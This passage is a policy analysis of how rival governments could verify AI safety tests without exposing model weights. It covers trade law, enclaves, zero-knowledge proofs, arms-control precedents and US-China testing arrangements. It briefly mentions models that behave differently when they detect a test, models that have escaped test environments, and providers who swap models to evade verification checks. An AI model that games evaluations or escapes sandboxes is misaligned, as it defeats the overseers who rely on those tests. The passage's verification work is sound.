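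If a country required a safety certificate for robots that use AI, a manufacturer could not itself bring a case under Article 5.2.3, but its government could use the article to challenge a demand for training settings that no test in the scheme used. Like the rest of the agreement, the rule would probably not help a company that sells access to a closed model as a service, and it would not cover a study like the one of Kimi K3.

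Several trade agreements protect source code more directly. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, forbids each government to demand source code, or an "algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for the sale or use of software from the other two countries. Canada, for example, could not demand code from every American AI company that wants to sell software there. Regulators and courts may still require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation or inspection, such as one after an accident, with safeguards against disclosure.

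The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in 2024, has a similar ban, but it covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Governments may still require a company to change its code to comply with the law. The agreement has no general exception for regulators like the one in the USMCA, so a member that wanted to inspect a popular chatbot's code might have to rely on broader exceptions, such as the one for security.

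Neither clause applies between the United States and China. China applied to join the CPTPP in 2021 but is not a member, and the United States left the agreement's forerunner in 2017. The United States has also become less keen on such clauses. In October 2023 it withdrew support for one in WTO talks on digital trade, to keep room to regulate large technology companies at home.

In the "phase one" trade deal of January 2020, the United States and China agreed on terms for handling each other's business secrets. China promised that its officials would request no more information than they needed for a legitimate investigation or regulatory task. It also promised to limit access to the officials who needed the information and to exclude any outside expert who competed with the company. The United States affirmed that its own rules gave equivalent protection. Years of tariffs and mutual accusations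 have badly weakened the deal, but negotiators could use these terms as a starting point for language on AI inspections.

### Whether weights are source code

All these clauses date from when the valuable part of a program was the text programmers wrote. In a large AI model, that text may be short and partly public, and most of the value is in the weights. How much protection the clauses give therefore depends on whether "source code" includes the weights.

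On an ordinary reading, "source code" does not include model weights. Nobody writes weights, and a person who opens the file sees billions of numbers. The USMCA also refers to algorithms, but that term does not obviously cover weights either, because the agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps, and weights are the quantities those steps use. EU lawmakers also treated source code and weights as different things. Their rules for high-risk AI systems cover access to source code in one provision and access to "training and trained models", including their parameters, in another.

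The argument for including weights is based on the purpose of the clauses, which is to stop governments from making companies hand over the core of their software in exchange for market access. A government that took the weights would get far more than one that took the code. Treaty interpreters consider purpose, but they start from the ordinary meaning of the words, and it would be a stretch to read "code" as including billions of learned numbers. No trade tribunal seems to have ruled on this.

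If model weights do not count as "source code", a government bound by the USMCA or the CPTPP could demand them without breaching the source-code clause, although other rules on trade secrets might apply. The same reading would exclude weights from "source code" in Article 92 of the AI Act. The Commission could still argue that weights come under "further appropriate technical means", and a developer could reply that the power to access a model does not include the power to copy it. New agreements could avoid the dispute by naming weights, training data and engineering parameters separately.

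### A test for a suspect request

A developer cannot know a government's motives, so it has to judge the terms of the government's request. The cases and the legal rules suggest four conditions.

The government should request only what is necessary. It should name the safety question it wants to answer and explain why each item it requests is relevant to that question. Article 5.2.3 sets this standard, and a demand for everything a company knows about a model would not meet it.

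An inspection should also use the least intrusive means. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act lets market authorities see source code only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. An AI inspector could likewise begin with the lowest level of access needed to answer the question. Dong points out that cryptography can already prove some facts to an outsider without revealing anything about the weights or data.

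Reciprocity means that the government would accept the same request, on the same terms, for its own companies' models. This condition gives a government a reason to draft the request narrowly, because it expects its own companies to face the same one.

Finally, the parties should limit copying and sharing by agreeing where the information stays, who may see it, what else anyone may do with it, and when it will be destroyed. Given what happened in Iraq, these limits should also cover the inspectors' own equipment.

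A company that refuses a request meeting all four conditions gives others a reason to doubt its model, but they can infer very little from a refusal if the request fails badly on any one condition.

Full access to the code was intrusive, but the Huawei centre does well on necessity, because British networks depended on the equipment and testers who saw only its behaviour could easily have missed a hidden flaw. The limits on copying were unusually good, since the inspectors worked for Huawei in a building that both sides had approved. However, the inspectors could still remember any flaws they found, and the agency that supervised them had a use for flaws. Reciprocity was the weakest point. Britain had no such centre for Huawei's European rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, so it could not say whether their code was any better.

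On paper, UNSCOM's camera relays would have passed. The inspectors needed to watch the sites, and sending pictures by radio was no more intrusive than collecting tapes. The inspections were deliberately not reciprocal, because the Security Council had imposed them on Iraq, which had invaded its neighbour and used chemical weapons. That seems a fair exception to reciprocity, but it would not cover two powers negotiating as equals over AI.

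The American role in UNSCOM fails the test on sharing even if the disputed antennas never existed, because officials admitted keeping intercepts unrelated to disarmament. If the antennas did exist, reading the request would not have revealed them, and someone would have had to open the relay stations and look. For the same reason, a developer that lets a foreign tester run the tester's own software next to the model weights should have the right to read that software first.

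## Testing a model without handing over its weights

A developer that accepts a narrow request from a foreign tester still has to protect the model's weights during the test. It can invite the tester onto its premises, run the test inside a sealed part of a computer, prove the score mathematically, or split the calculation so that neither party sees the other's data. All four methods can keep the weights from the tester, but they differ in whom the two sides must trust, how large a model they can handle and whether the developer sees the test questions.

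### Tying a score to a model

A developer could submit a cautious version of its model for testing and then sell a more capable version under the same name. The test score would be accurate for the version submitted but would not apply to the one customers use. British inspectors had this problem with Huawei, which could not prove that the code they had read was the code in its equipment.

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix which model it means without revealing the weights. Before the test, the developer publishes *H*(*W*), a hash of the weights *W*. The hash is a fingerprint perhaps 64 characters long, and nobody can practically recover the weights from it or find other weights that share it.

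The fingerprint alone does not show which weights a computer is running. Someone has to confirm that the tested model matches *H*(*W*), and later that the public service does. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues propose that a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider, which must then prove that weights with the published fingerprint produce that answer. The provider can reply at once and prove later, so ordinary users don't have to wait. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 answers challenged at random would include at least one of these with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

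A useful commitment would also cover the product's hidden instructions, filters and tools. Any update changes the fingerprint, so the old certificate stops applying until someone tests the new version or decides the change was too small to matter.

### A supervised test on the developer's premises

The tester brings questions and software, and the developer's staff read the software before loading the model onto a computer with no outside connection. A program that both sides have checked then calculates the model's fingerprint while they watch. The tester runs the test, and both sides review the results before anything leaves the room.

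This works today, at normal speed and for a model of any size. The developer can also allow fine-tuning or white-box analysis if the safety question requires it. But the developer owns the computer and could rig it to display the right fingerprint while running a different model, or to record the visitors' test questions. The developer, in turn, has to trust that the visitors take away only the agreed results.

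A limit on outgoing data reduces that second risk. A closed model with 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each occupies 2.8 terabytes. If only one megabyte of results may leave the test room each day, copying the weights out would take

2.8 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per day = 2.8 million days,

or about 7,700 years. A thief could store each weight in half a byte, at some cost in quality, and would still need more than 3,800 years. The limit is much weaker if the model is a light adaptation of a public one, because the thief then needs only the differences. Those can fit in 100 megabytes, which would take 100 days.

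The cap does little to protect small pieces of information. A description of the architecture and training settings fits in a few pages, and a working jailbreak fits in a paragraph. One megabyte of English text is roughly 250,000 tokens, so a month of testing could release more than seven million tokens of answers. A competitor could use them to distil a narrow skill into its own model.

The two sides therefore need to agree on what kind of results may leave the room, as well as how much. Scores and short extracts reveal far less than transcripts. For tests of agents, the cap would make it impractical to remove the transcripts anyway. The billion tokens from ten attempts at the simulated network attack would fill about four gigabytes and take 11 years to remove at a megabyte a day, so the testers would have to read the transcripts in the room.

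### A secure enclave

A secure enclave lets the two sides use a computer without trusting its operator. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the computer's chip, which uses them to sign statements about the software it is running. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory, so the operator can't read it.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a test that uses both features:

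1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement linking the key to that software.
2. The developer and the tester each check the signature and compare the software's hash with the published one. If both match, the developer encrypts the weights with the key and sends them in, and the tester does the same with the questions and test code.
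3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and releases a single overall score.
4. The chip signs a statement that joins the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the test code. The statement goes into a public log.
5. The public service later runs in an enclave too, which stops if the hash of the loaded weights differs from the one in the log.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no access to the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run large models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues give a lower figure of 21.7 times, but that matches their cost for an ordinary processor without the enclave. Adding the enclave roughly doubles the cost again.

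They also stored each of the model's weights in four bits so that it would fit into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while the version on the GPU scored 58.9%. The enclave can certify that it made the compressed model from the full one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. A government that tested only the compressed model could underestimate what the public version can do.

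GPU enclaves remove most of the slowdown. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave with one Nvidia H100, a GPU made for data centres. It puts the extra computing at under 5%, citing earlier measurements by Nvidia. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks that put it at less than 7%. A 2024 pilot of the same approach by UK AISI and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, and five rows of test data. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than the hardware does.

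### Keeping the questions from the developer

Testers also have reason to keep their questions secret. A developer that sees the questions can train on them. Questions about a particular pathogen or type of network would also reveal to a foreign developer what the testing government is worried about.

The Google test was designed to protect both Google and the testers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing organisation, chose prompts that no model had processed, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts before they entered the enclave, decrypted the answers and had its staff grade them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second private set of prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

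Each side may bring code that the other isn't allowed to read, and this hidden code could copy the other side's data out. The design therefore lets a party hide part of its code only if software confirms that the hidden part uses nothing but approved functions. These functions do things like multiply tables of numbers, and none of them can send data anywhere.

Google did not meet that condition. Its model relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody outside Google could check all the code, and AVERI accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI was relying on Google as the model's owner, the computer's operator and the body vouching for the enclave. That may be reasonable for an organisation working with Google, but a Chinese institute would probably not accept it.

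Rival governments would also have trouble trusting the chips. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, and a manufacturer that misused its signing keys could certify a fake enclave as genuine. Researchers have also found several ways to attack enclaves, some of which need physical access to the machine. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research group FAR.AI's summary of a May meeting, concludes that signed statements from hardware are probably not enough on their own when a hostile state controls the data centre.

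Running the test separately on chips from several manufacturers would let each government rely on the result from the chip it trusts. But the weights would be in every enclave, and Schnabl and colleagues warn that one compromised chip could leak them. An open-weight model avoids this risk because its weights are already public, so only the tester's questions need protection.

### A zero-knowledge proof of a score

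A zero-knowledge proof lets the tester rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chip. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights and receives the questions. It runs the model, then calculates a proof that the committed weights produced those answers to those questions. The tester checks the proof on an ordinary computer and learns nothing else about the weights.

The basic trick is to check a long calculation at random points. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, such as *Z* = *WX*. To check *Z* without repeating the whole multiplication, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers **r** and test whether

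*Z***r** = *W*(*X***r**).

In arithmetic that uses *p* different numbers, a wrong *Z* passes with probability at most 1/*p*, or about one in two billion if *p* is around two billion. Real proof systems extend such checks to the whole model and make a wrong result far less likely to pass. They also hide the intermediate values, so the verifier never needs *W*.

South and colleagues describe two ways to prove a model's score using proofs of its individual answers. The developer can publish those proofs together, which exposes the answers, or add another proof that counts the correct answers and reveals only the total. Either way, the developer needs the questions to calculate the proof. The proof does not show whether the developer had already trained the model on those questions, so a tester has to use new ones each time.

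In 2024, the method used by South and colleagues worked only for tiny language models. It took 46 minutes to prove that a single token came from a model with 250,000 parameters, and the file used to make the proofs took up 219 gigabytes. zkLLM, a specialised system from the same year, took close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

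*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a measured time of 388 seconds for zkLLM on a seven-billion-parameter model and proposes a much faster check. The provider commits to every step of its calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals one random path through it. But the proof must include the weights on that path, so repeated checks would gradually expose a closed model.

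Anthropic published a far larger demonstration, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. It proves that replies came from an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Producing the proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the prompts normally.

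FlashProve has limits that matter for official testing. It reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and it hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left for later. The developers proved the protocol's security with Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but that guarantee does not cover the fast software most people would use.

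FlashProve also proves the output of an integer copy of the model. Providers normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can vary from run to run. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's first choice at every token. If two versions disagree on 6.8% of tokens, and the disagreements are independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies will match throughout. A regulator that wanted an exact match would have to require the company to serve the integer version to the public as well.

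*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies that are much longer. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about six cents. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. A developer that gave one proof per question on a 2,000-question test would reach that number the tenth time it ran the test. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models.

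Another system, described in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), avoids the integer copy. The provider serves its usual model, records the intermediate results and proves that a random sample of the steps is correct to within normal rounding error. If at least half the work is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that could try 2⁶⁴ times would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing.

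But a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of the work takes 691 checks of each kind instead of 105. Song's full demonstration used a weaker security setting and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and it took 450 seconds of GPU time.

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation hides both the weights and the questions without a special chip. The developer splits each weight *w* into two numbers that add up to it, *w*₁ and *w*₂, choosing the first at random. It keeps one and sends the other to the tester, to whom it looks like noise. The tester splits each number *x* in the questions in the same way. Multiplying a weight by an input then gives

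*wx* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₁*x*₂ + *w*₂*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

The developer can calculate *w*₁*x*₁ alone, and the tester can calculate *w*₂*x*₂. The other two terms combine numbers that different parties hold, so the computers must exchange disguised messages to calculate them. They repeat this through the whole model and combine only the two halves of the final score.

Each party must trust the mathematics and, in the versions that need less computation, must also trust the other to follow the procedure. Some faster versions add a third computer and assume that no two of the three operators collude. The developer could also feed in the wrong weights, so the calculation would have to check them against the published commitment, which adds more computation.

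The method is far too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead to communication between the parties. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites a result of about five minutes per token for a seven-billion-parameter model. For 70 billion parameters, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) projects 18 to 58 gigabytes of traffic per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes to send over a 100-megabit connection. At that rate, a thousand one-token multiple-choice answers would take 17 to 53 days, not counting the traffic needed to read the questions.

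### The distance to frontier models

One attempt at the simulated network attack may use 100 million tokens. The table shows how long each prototype would take to process that many tokens on a single set-up at its measured speed. These times are optimistic extrapolations, because most of the prototypes could not handle a task that long.

| Prototype | Model size (parameters) | Measured speed | Time for 100 million tokens |
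|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave without a GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion | 1.84 tokens a second | 1.7 years |
| Zero-knowledge proof, 2024 (South and colleagues) | 250,000 | 46 minutes a token | 8,800 years |
| Proof that is not zero-knowledge (Solberg) | 32 billion | 44 tokens a second | 26 days |
| Zero-knowledge proof, 2026 (FlashProve) | 400 billion | 110 tokens a second | 10.5 days |
| Multi-party computation | 7 billion | 5 minutes a token | 950 years |

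GPU enclaves are fast enough, but so far they are too small. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of the 2.8-terabyte model alone would fill 35 of them. The enclaves would have to exchange data over encrypted links, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current enclaves as generally unsuitable for models with several terabytes of weights.

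FlashProve is closer to frontier size, but its 1,024-token window is too short for testing agents that have to remember hours of work. A test of short questions is already practical. If each of 2,000 questions, together with its answer, filled one window, a single H100 could generate all the proofs in about five hours, and a tester could check them in about nine. Someone would still have to grade the answers, and if the developer used another AI model as the judge, the developer would have to prove that model's work too.

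For the strongest closed models, a supervised test is the only one of these methods that works at full scale today. A developer could let visitors run long agent tests under supervision on its premises, and later produce proofs for some short answers from its public service. Matching fingerprints would then link the tests to the public service, provided the developer served the version it had committed to.

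### Two precedents from arms control

Weapons inspectors have long faced similar conflicts over secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member country. Under the treaty's managed access rules, the inspected country can protect unrelated secrets by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and limiting chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. It may also let inspectors see only some rooms, which they choose at random. It must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that anything it hides doesn't break the treaty.

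No member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so governments have tried out this form of managed access mainly in exercises.

In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a stricter method for checking nuclear warheads. Disarmament inspectors want to know that a warhead is real, but its design is secret. The method compares the warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, such as one the inspectors picked from a deployed missile.

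A machine sends neutrons through the object and counts how many reach each detector on the other side. The counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the host country secretly loads each detector beforehand. If *n* neutrons should pass through a genuine warhead at some point, the host loads that detector with *N* − *n* counts, where *N* is the same for every detector. After the measurement, the total is

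(*N* − *n*) + *n* = *N*.

Apart from random noise, the inspector sees the same number everywhere and so learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets through a different number of neutrons, some totals will be wrong.

The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. A set loaded for the fake exposes the cheating if it is placed behind the reference. A cheating host escapes detection half the time in one round, but only about once in a thousand times over ten rounds. The 2014 paper tested the idea in simulations, and a 2016 experiment demonstrated it with metal cubes.

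A supervised AI test is much like managed access. Inspectors can follow up on surprises, but an experienced one may guess what is under a cover. The warhead method reveals almost nothing except whether an object matches the reference. A commitment to model weights works similarly but is more precise, because two files either have the same fingerprint or they don't. A match is not evidence of safety in either case, so an AI inspection also needs a test score. Neither technique can find a warhead or a model that its owner never declared.

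### Dong's proposal and the American worry

Dong uses the same history to argue that China and the United States don't need to trust each other before they cooperate. Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections, so neither side had to depend only on the other's good intentions. Dong wants AI developers to have their models tested before release for the ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, deceive and manipulate. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Mathematical proofs could also confirm that some of the code a model writes does what it should.

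FlashProve supports Dong's point about cryptography for short replies. Proving what an agent did with many tools over a long task is much harder.

Dong concedes that verification will not stop governments arguing over red lines and over where the test data come from. Arms control is only a limited guide, since models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. A zero-knowledge proof would correctly certify the answers of a model that behaved well only because it had detected the test. Dong concludes that checks must be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

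Joint design worries some Americans. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that the United States shared permissive action links (locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons) with the Soviet Union. The United States did not share them with Pakistan, partly because it feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

RAND sees a similar danger in AI. A test of hacking ability can also serve as training material for hacking, and research into how models work has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. RAND considers cooperation on risk management or incident reporting safer. It acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter.

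The worry is reasonable for tests and research methods but weaker for verification tools. Anthropic and Solberg have already published their code, and a proof of which weights produced an answer doesn't teach anyone to train better ones. Enclaves pose more of a problem because the best ones need advanced American chips, and under Washington's November restrictions even a joint test in a third country might need an exemption. A double-blind test would avoid one of the risks RAND describes, since American testers could measure a Chinese model's hacking ability without giving its developer the questions.

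## Who could issue results that rival governments accept

A double-blind test can hide the model weights from the tester and the questions from the developer, but somebody still has to choose the questions and announce the score. Beijing's complaint about American safety tests is mostly about who does those two jobs. The table compares five ways to divide them, each in its simplest form. Governments could combine them.

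| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Who runs them | Who sees the model | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint assessments among allies | The allies | Their government institutes | The allies | Each ally decides for its own market |
| Reciprocal testing by rivals | The two governments, by negotiation | Each tests the other's models | The rival's institute | Each decides, and may face a bad report in return |
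| Shared methods, separate national tests | Both governments together | Each tests its own models | Only the home government | The home government decides, and may keep quiet |
| Accredited private laboratories | A standards body | Laboratories that developers hire | The laboratory | The model gets no certificate, and governments may bar it |
| Neutral international agency | The agency, under rules its members adopt | The agency's staff | The agency | The agency reports to its members, who decide |

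### Joint assessments among allies

The United States and Britain used the first arrangement for Kimi K3. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published by Just Security, former State Department official Daniel Remler calls for close partners to conduct such assessments routinely, partly to make it harder for Beijing to dismiss any later restrictions as American protectionism. The plan builds on the International Network and would add testing bodies from India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. Remler estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI enough capacity to test Chinese models regularly.

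The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute founded it in November 2024, and Britain now coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. So far the Network has published methods and the results of joint exercises, but has not declared any model safe or unsafe. Its American member, CAISI, also has political aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote practices that reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", a phrase that officials in Beijing will assume refers to China.

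A second country's signature partly answers the charge of protectionism. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, also promotes American exports, so a Chinese company has reason to doubt its findings. Britain has less to gain from keeping Chinese models out. Chatham House argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt firms that cannot afford the largest American laboratories' fees, and that Britain should not copy American restrictions. A critical report from UK AISI is more convincing if the British market stays open to the model.

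Remler's plan would weaken that effect, because Washington would use the results to restrict Chinese models. Including Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, would also give China a reason to reject the assessments regardless of their quality. China would still have no part in choosing the tests or the pass mark, however many allies signed a report.

Joint assessments of open-weight models don't add to the risk that testing is used as a pretext, because the allies can download the weights like anyone else. The risk is higher for a Chinese company that keeps its weights private. It would have to admit institutes from several countries, some of which share intelligence with one another, and one institute's promise of confidentiality would mean little unless the others also kept the information confidential.

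The United States and the United Kingdom have already taken the first step, and other allies are preparing for further steps. Australia and Canada plan to develop testing methods together under the Australian government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*.

### Rivals testing each other

Reciprocal testing would answer the Chinese objection more directly, because Chinese testers would judge GPT-6 Astra on the same terms as American testers judge Kimi K3. Yuyuantantian has made a related suggestion, that countries jointly test for severe dangers. Neither government appears to have offered the other access to a closed model.

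China would first have to name a tester. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 with an event at the Paris AI summit, presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China in international discussions. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. They credibly claimed to have the government's support, but the exact relationship was unclear in mid-2025, and CnAISDA did not test models itself. A deal between CAISI and CnAISDA would therefore pair a government laboratory with a body that mainly represents China abroad.

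Some of CnAISDA's members do run tests, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues found that these tests sometimes resemble foreign tests for catastrophic risks, though their quality was not always clear. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the industry ministry and offers testing services to the military industry. OpenAI would have good reason to ask whether that centre could see what a Chinese tester learned.

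This arrangement carries the highest pretext risk of the five, because the rival itself gets the access. Reciprocity restrains both sides somewhat, since a government that asks for training records must expect a request for its own companies' records. But the exchange would be uneven as long as American testers can already download most leading Chinese models. Retaliation could also distort the findings. An institute might soften its criticism to avoid a critical report in return, or publish a harsh report in revenge.

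If the two governments wanted a single verdict on each model, they would also need a rule for disagreements. Suppose that an honest laboratory wrongly fails 5% of safe models and wrongly passes 20% of dangerous ones, and that the two laboratories make their mistakes independently. Under a strict rule, a model fails if either laboratory fails it. The joint error rates are then

safe models failed: 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

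dangerous models passed: 0.2² = 4%.

Under a lenient rule, a model fails only if both laboratories fail it, and the rates become

safe models failed: 0.05² ≈ 0.3%

dangerous models passed: 1 − 0.8² = 36%.

Neither rule works if the laboratories are partisan. The lenient rule passes every model if each laboratory passes all models from its own country, and the strict rule fails every model if each laboratory fails all models from the rival country.

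### Shared methods and separate tests

The two countries could instead agree on methods and each test its own models. This is close to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected from the dialogue.

Some Chinese scholars want much the same. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly. Xiao sees room for agreement on evaluation methods, what governments should expect of developers before a release, and how to classify risks and report incidents. Xiao thinks misuse by criminals and terrorists is the most promising place to start. Experts would meet online or in third countries, so that they could disagree openly without worrying that attending might make later travel harder or embarrass their employers.

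Xiao also proposes that agencies in each country name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller crisis channel. Xiao criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for asking for substantive technical talks without having published a clear agenda for them by early September. As a result, Xiao writes, the United States has shaped many of the proposed topics.

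Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar case at a Brookings event on 6 October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Sheehan said technical exchanges could improve safety without requiring either country to accept binding limits. Sheehan's examples were tests for loss of human control, tests of models that may recognise they are being tested, and sandboxes (closed test environments) that a model cannot escape. American and Chinese models have both escaped from test environments, so each side has something to learn. Neither would have to reveal how it trains its models.

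At the same event, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework at this stage. He said the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. His objection is a serious problem for Dong's comparison with the Cold War, when the superpowers could count missiles, because Washington and Beijing have no agreed measure of a dangerous model. It is a weaker argument against exchanging test methods, since comparable tests would supply some of the missing data.

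Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing" of information about incidents, not test scores. The governments would begin with limited details of worrying events, including ones already in the news, and put off negotiating exactly what each must disclose. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that technical staff at existing safety institutes could do the work. Such an exchange would at least let each government find out how reliable the other's reports are before it had to rely on one for anything important.

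The two countries could also check each other's competence without using closed models. Each would run an agreed test on the same two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, and they would compare complete logs, as the International Network's members have done. If the scores matched, each government would have reason to believe that the other's laboratory could apply the method. But neither would have proof that the other's laboratory tested its own country's closed models honestly, because nobody abroad could repeat those tests.

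No country's result binds another under this arrangement, which avoids the objection to unilateral results but does not resolve it. The pretext risk is the lowest of the five because countries exchange only methods and scores. RAND's concern that a hacking test can also serve as training material still applies, but the governments could start with methods they have already published.

A formal standard would take longer, and its drafters would have to decide how much political content to include. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) report in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China filed 505 proposals with the standards bodies ISO and IEC in 2025, many of them on AI and the internet. They want the United States to take part in the drafting because they fear that Chinese standards will spread the Communist Party's rules on political content. Their concern applies to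 tests of political content, not to tests of hacking.

Both governments have moved slightly towards this arrangement. Testing methods are on the American agenda for the dialogue, but neither government appears to have announced a shared test. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

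### Accredited private laboratories

Private laboratories could do much of the testing instead of governments. In July 2026 MacCarthy proposed that a neutral technical body write standards for the risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test models against those standards and certify the ones that pass. The system would cover American and Chinese models, open and closed. The United States could enforce it for foreign open-weight models by allowing distributors such as cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face to host only certified ones.

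Several American proposals contain parts of this system. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. Just Security reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

These proposals would not make the results more acceptable in Beijing if an American agency wrote the standards and chose the auditors. MacCarthy suggests that China might adopt a similar system or "piggy-back off the US system". The second option is what Yuyuantantian objects to.

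Accreditation could also come from the system that already checks other products. In the *Walbrook AI QI Accord*, signed in London, organisations involved in standards, accreditation and testing support bringing AI into that system. Under it, an accreditation body confirms that a laboratory is competent, and accreditation bodies in different countries assess one another. China's national accreditation service and several American accreditors, including one that NIST runs, already belong to the same international arrangement for other kinds of testing. They could extend it to AI once they had a test standard to judge laboratories against, but they still lack one for dangerous capabilities.

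China has the beginnings of a private evaluation industry. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in July 2026. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A Chinese private evaluator can therefore publish unwelcome findings, at least about risks that also worry the government.

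Developers usually pay for their own audits, which gives a laboratory a reason to be lenient. A developer could also look around for a favourable result. If each laboratory wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time, and the developer tries five and publishes only the best result, the chance of getting at least one pass is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

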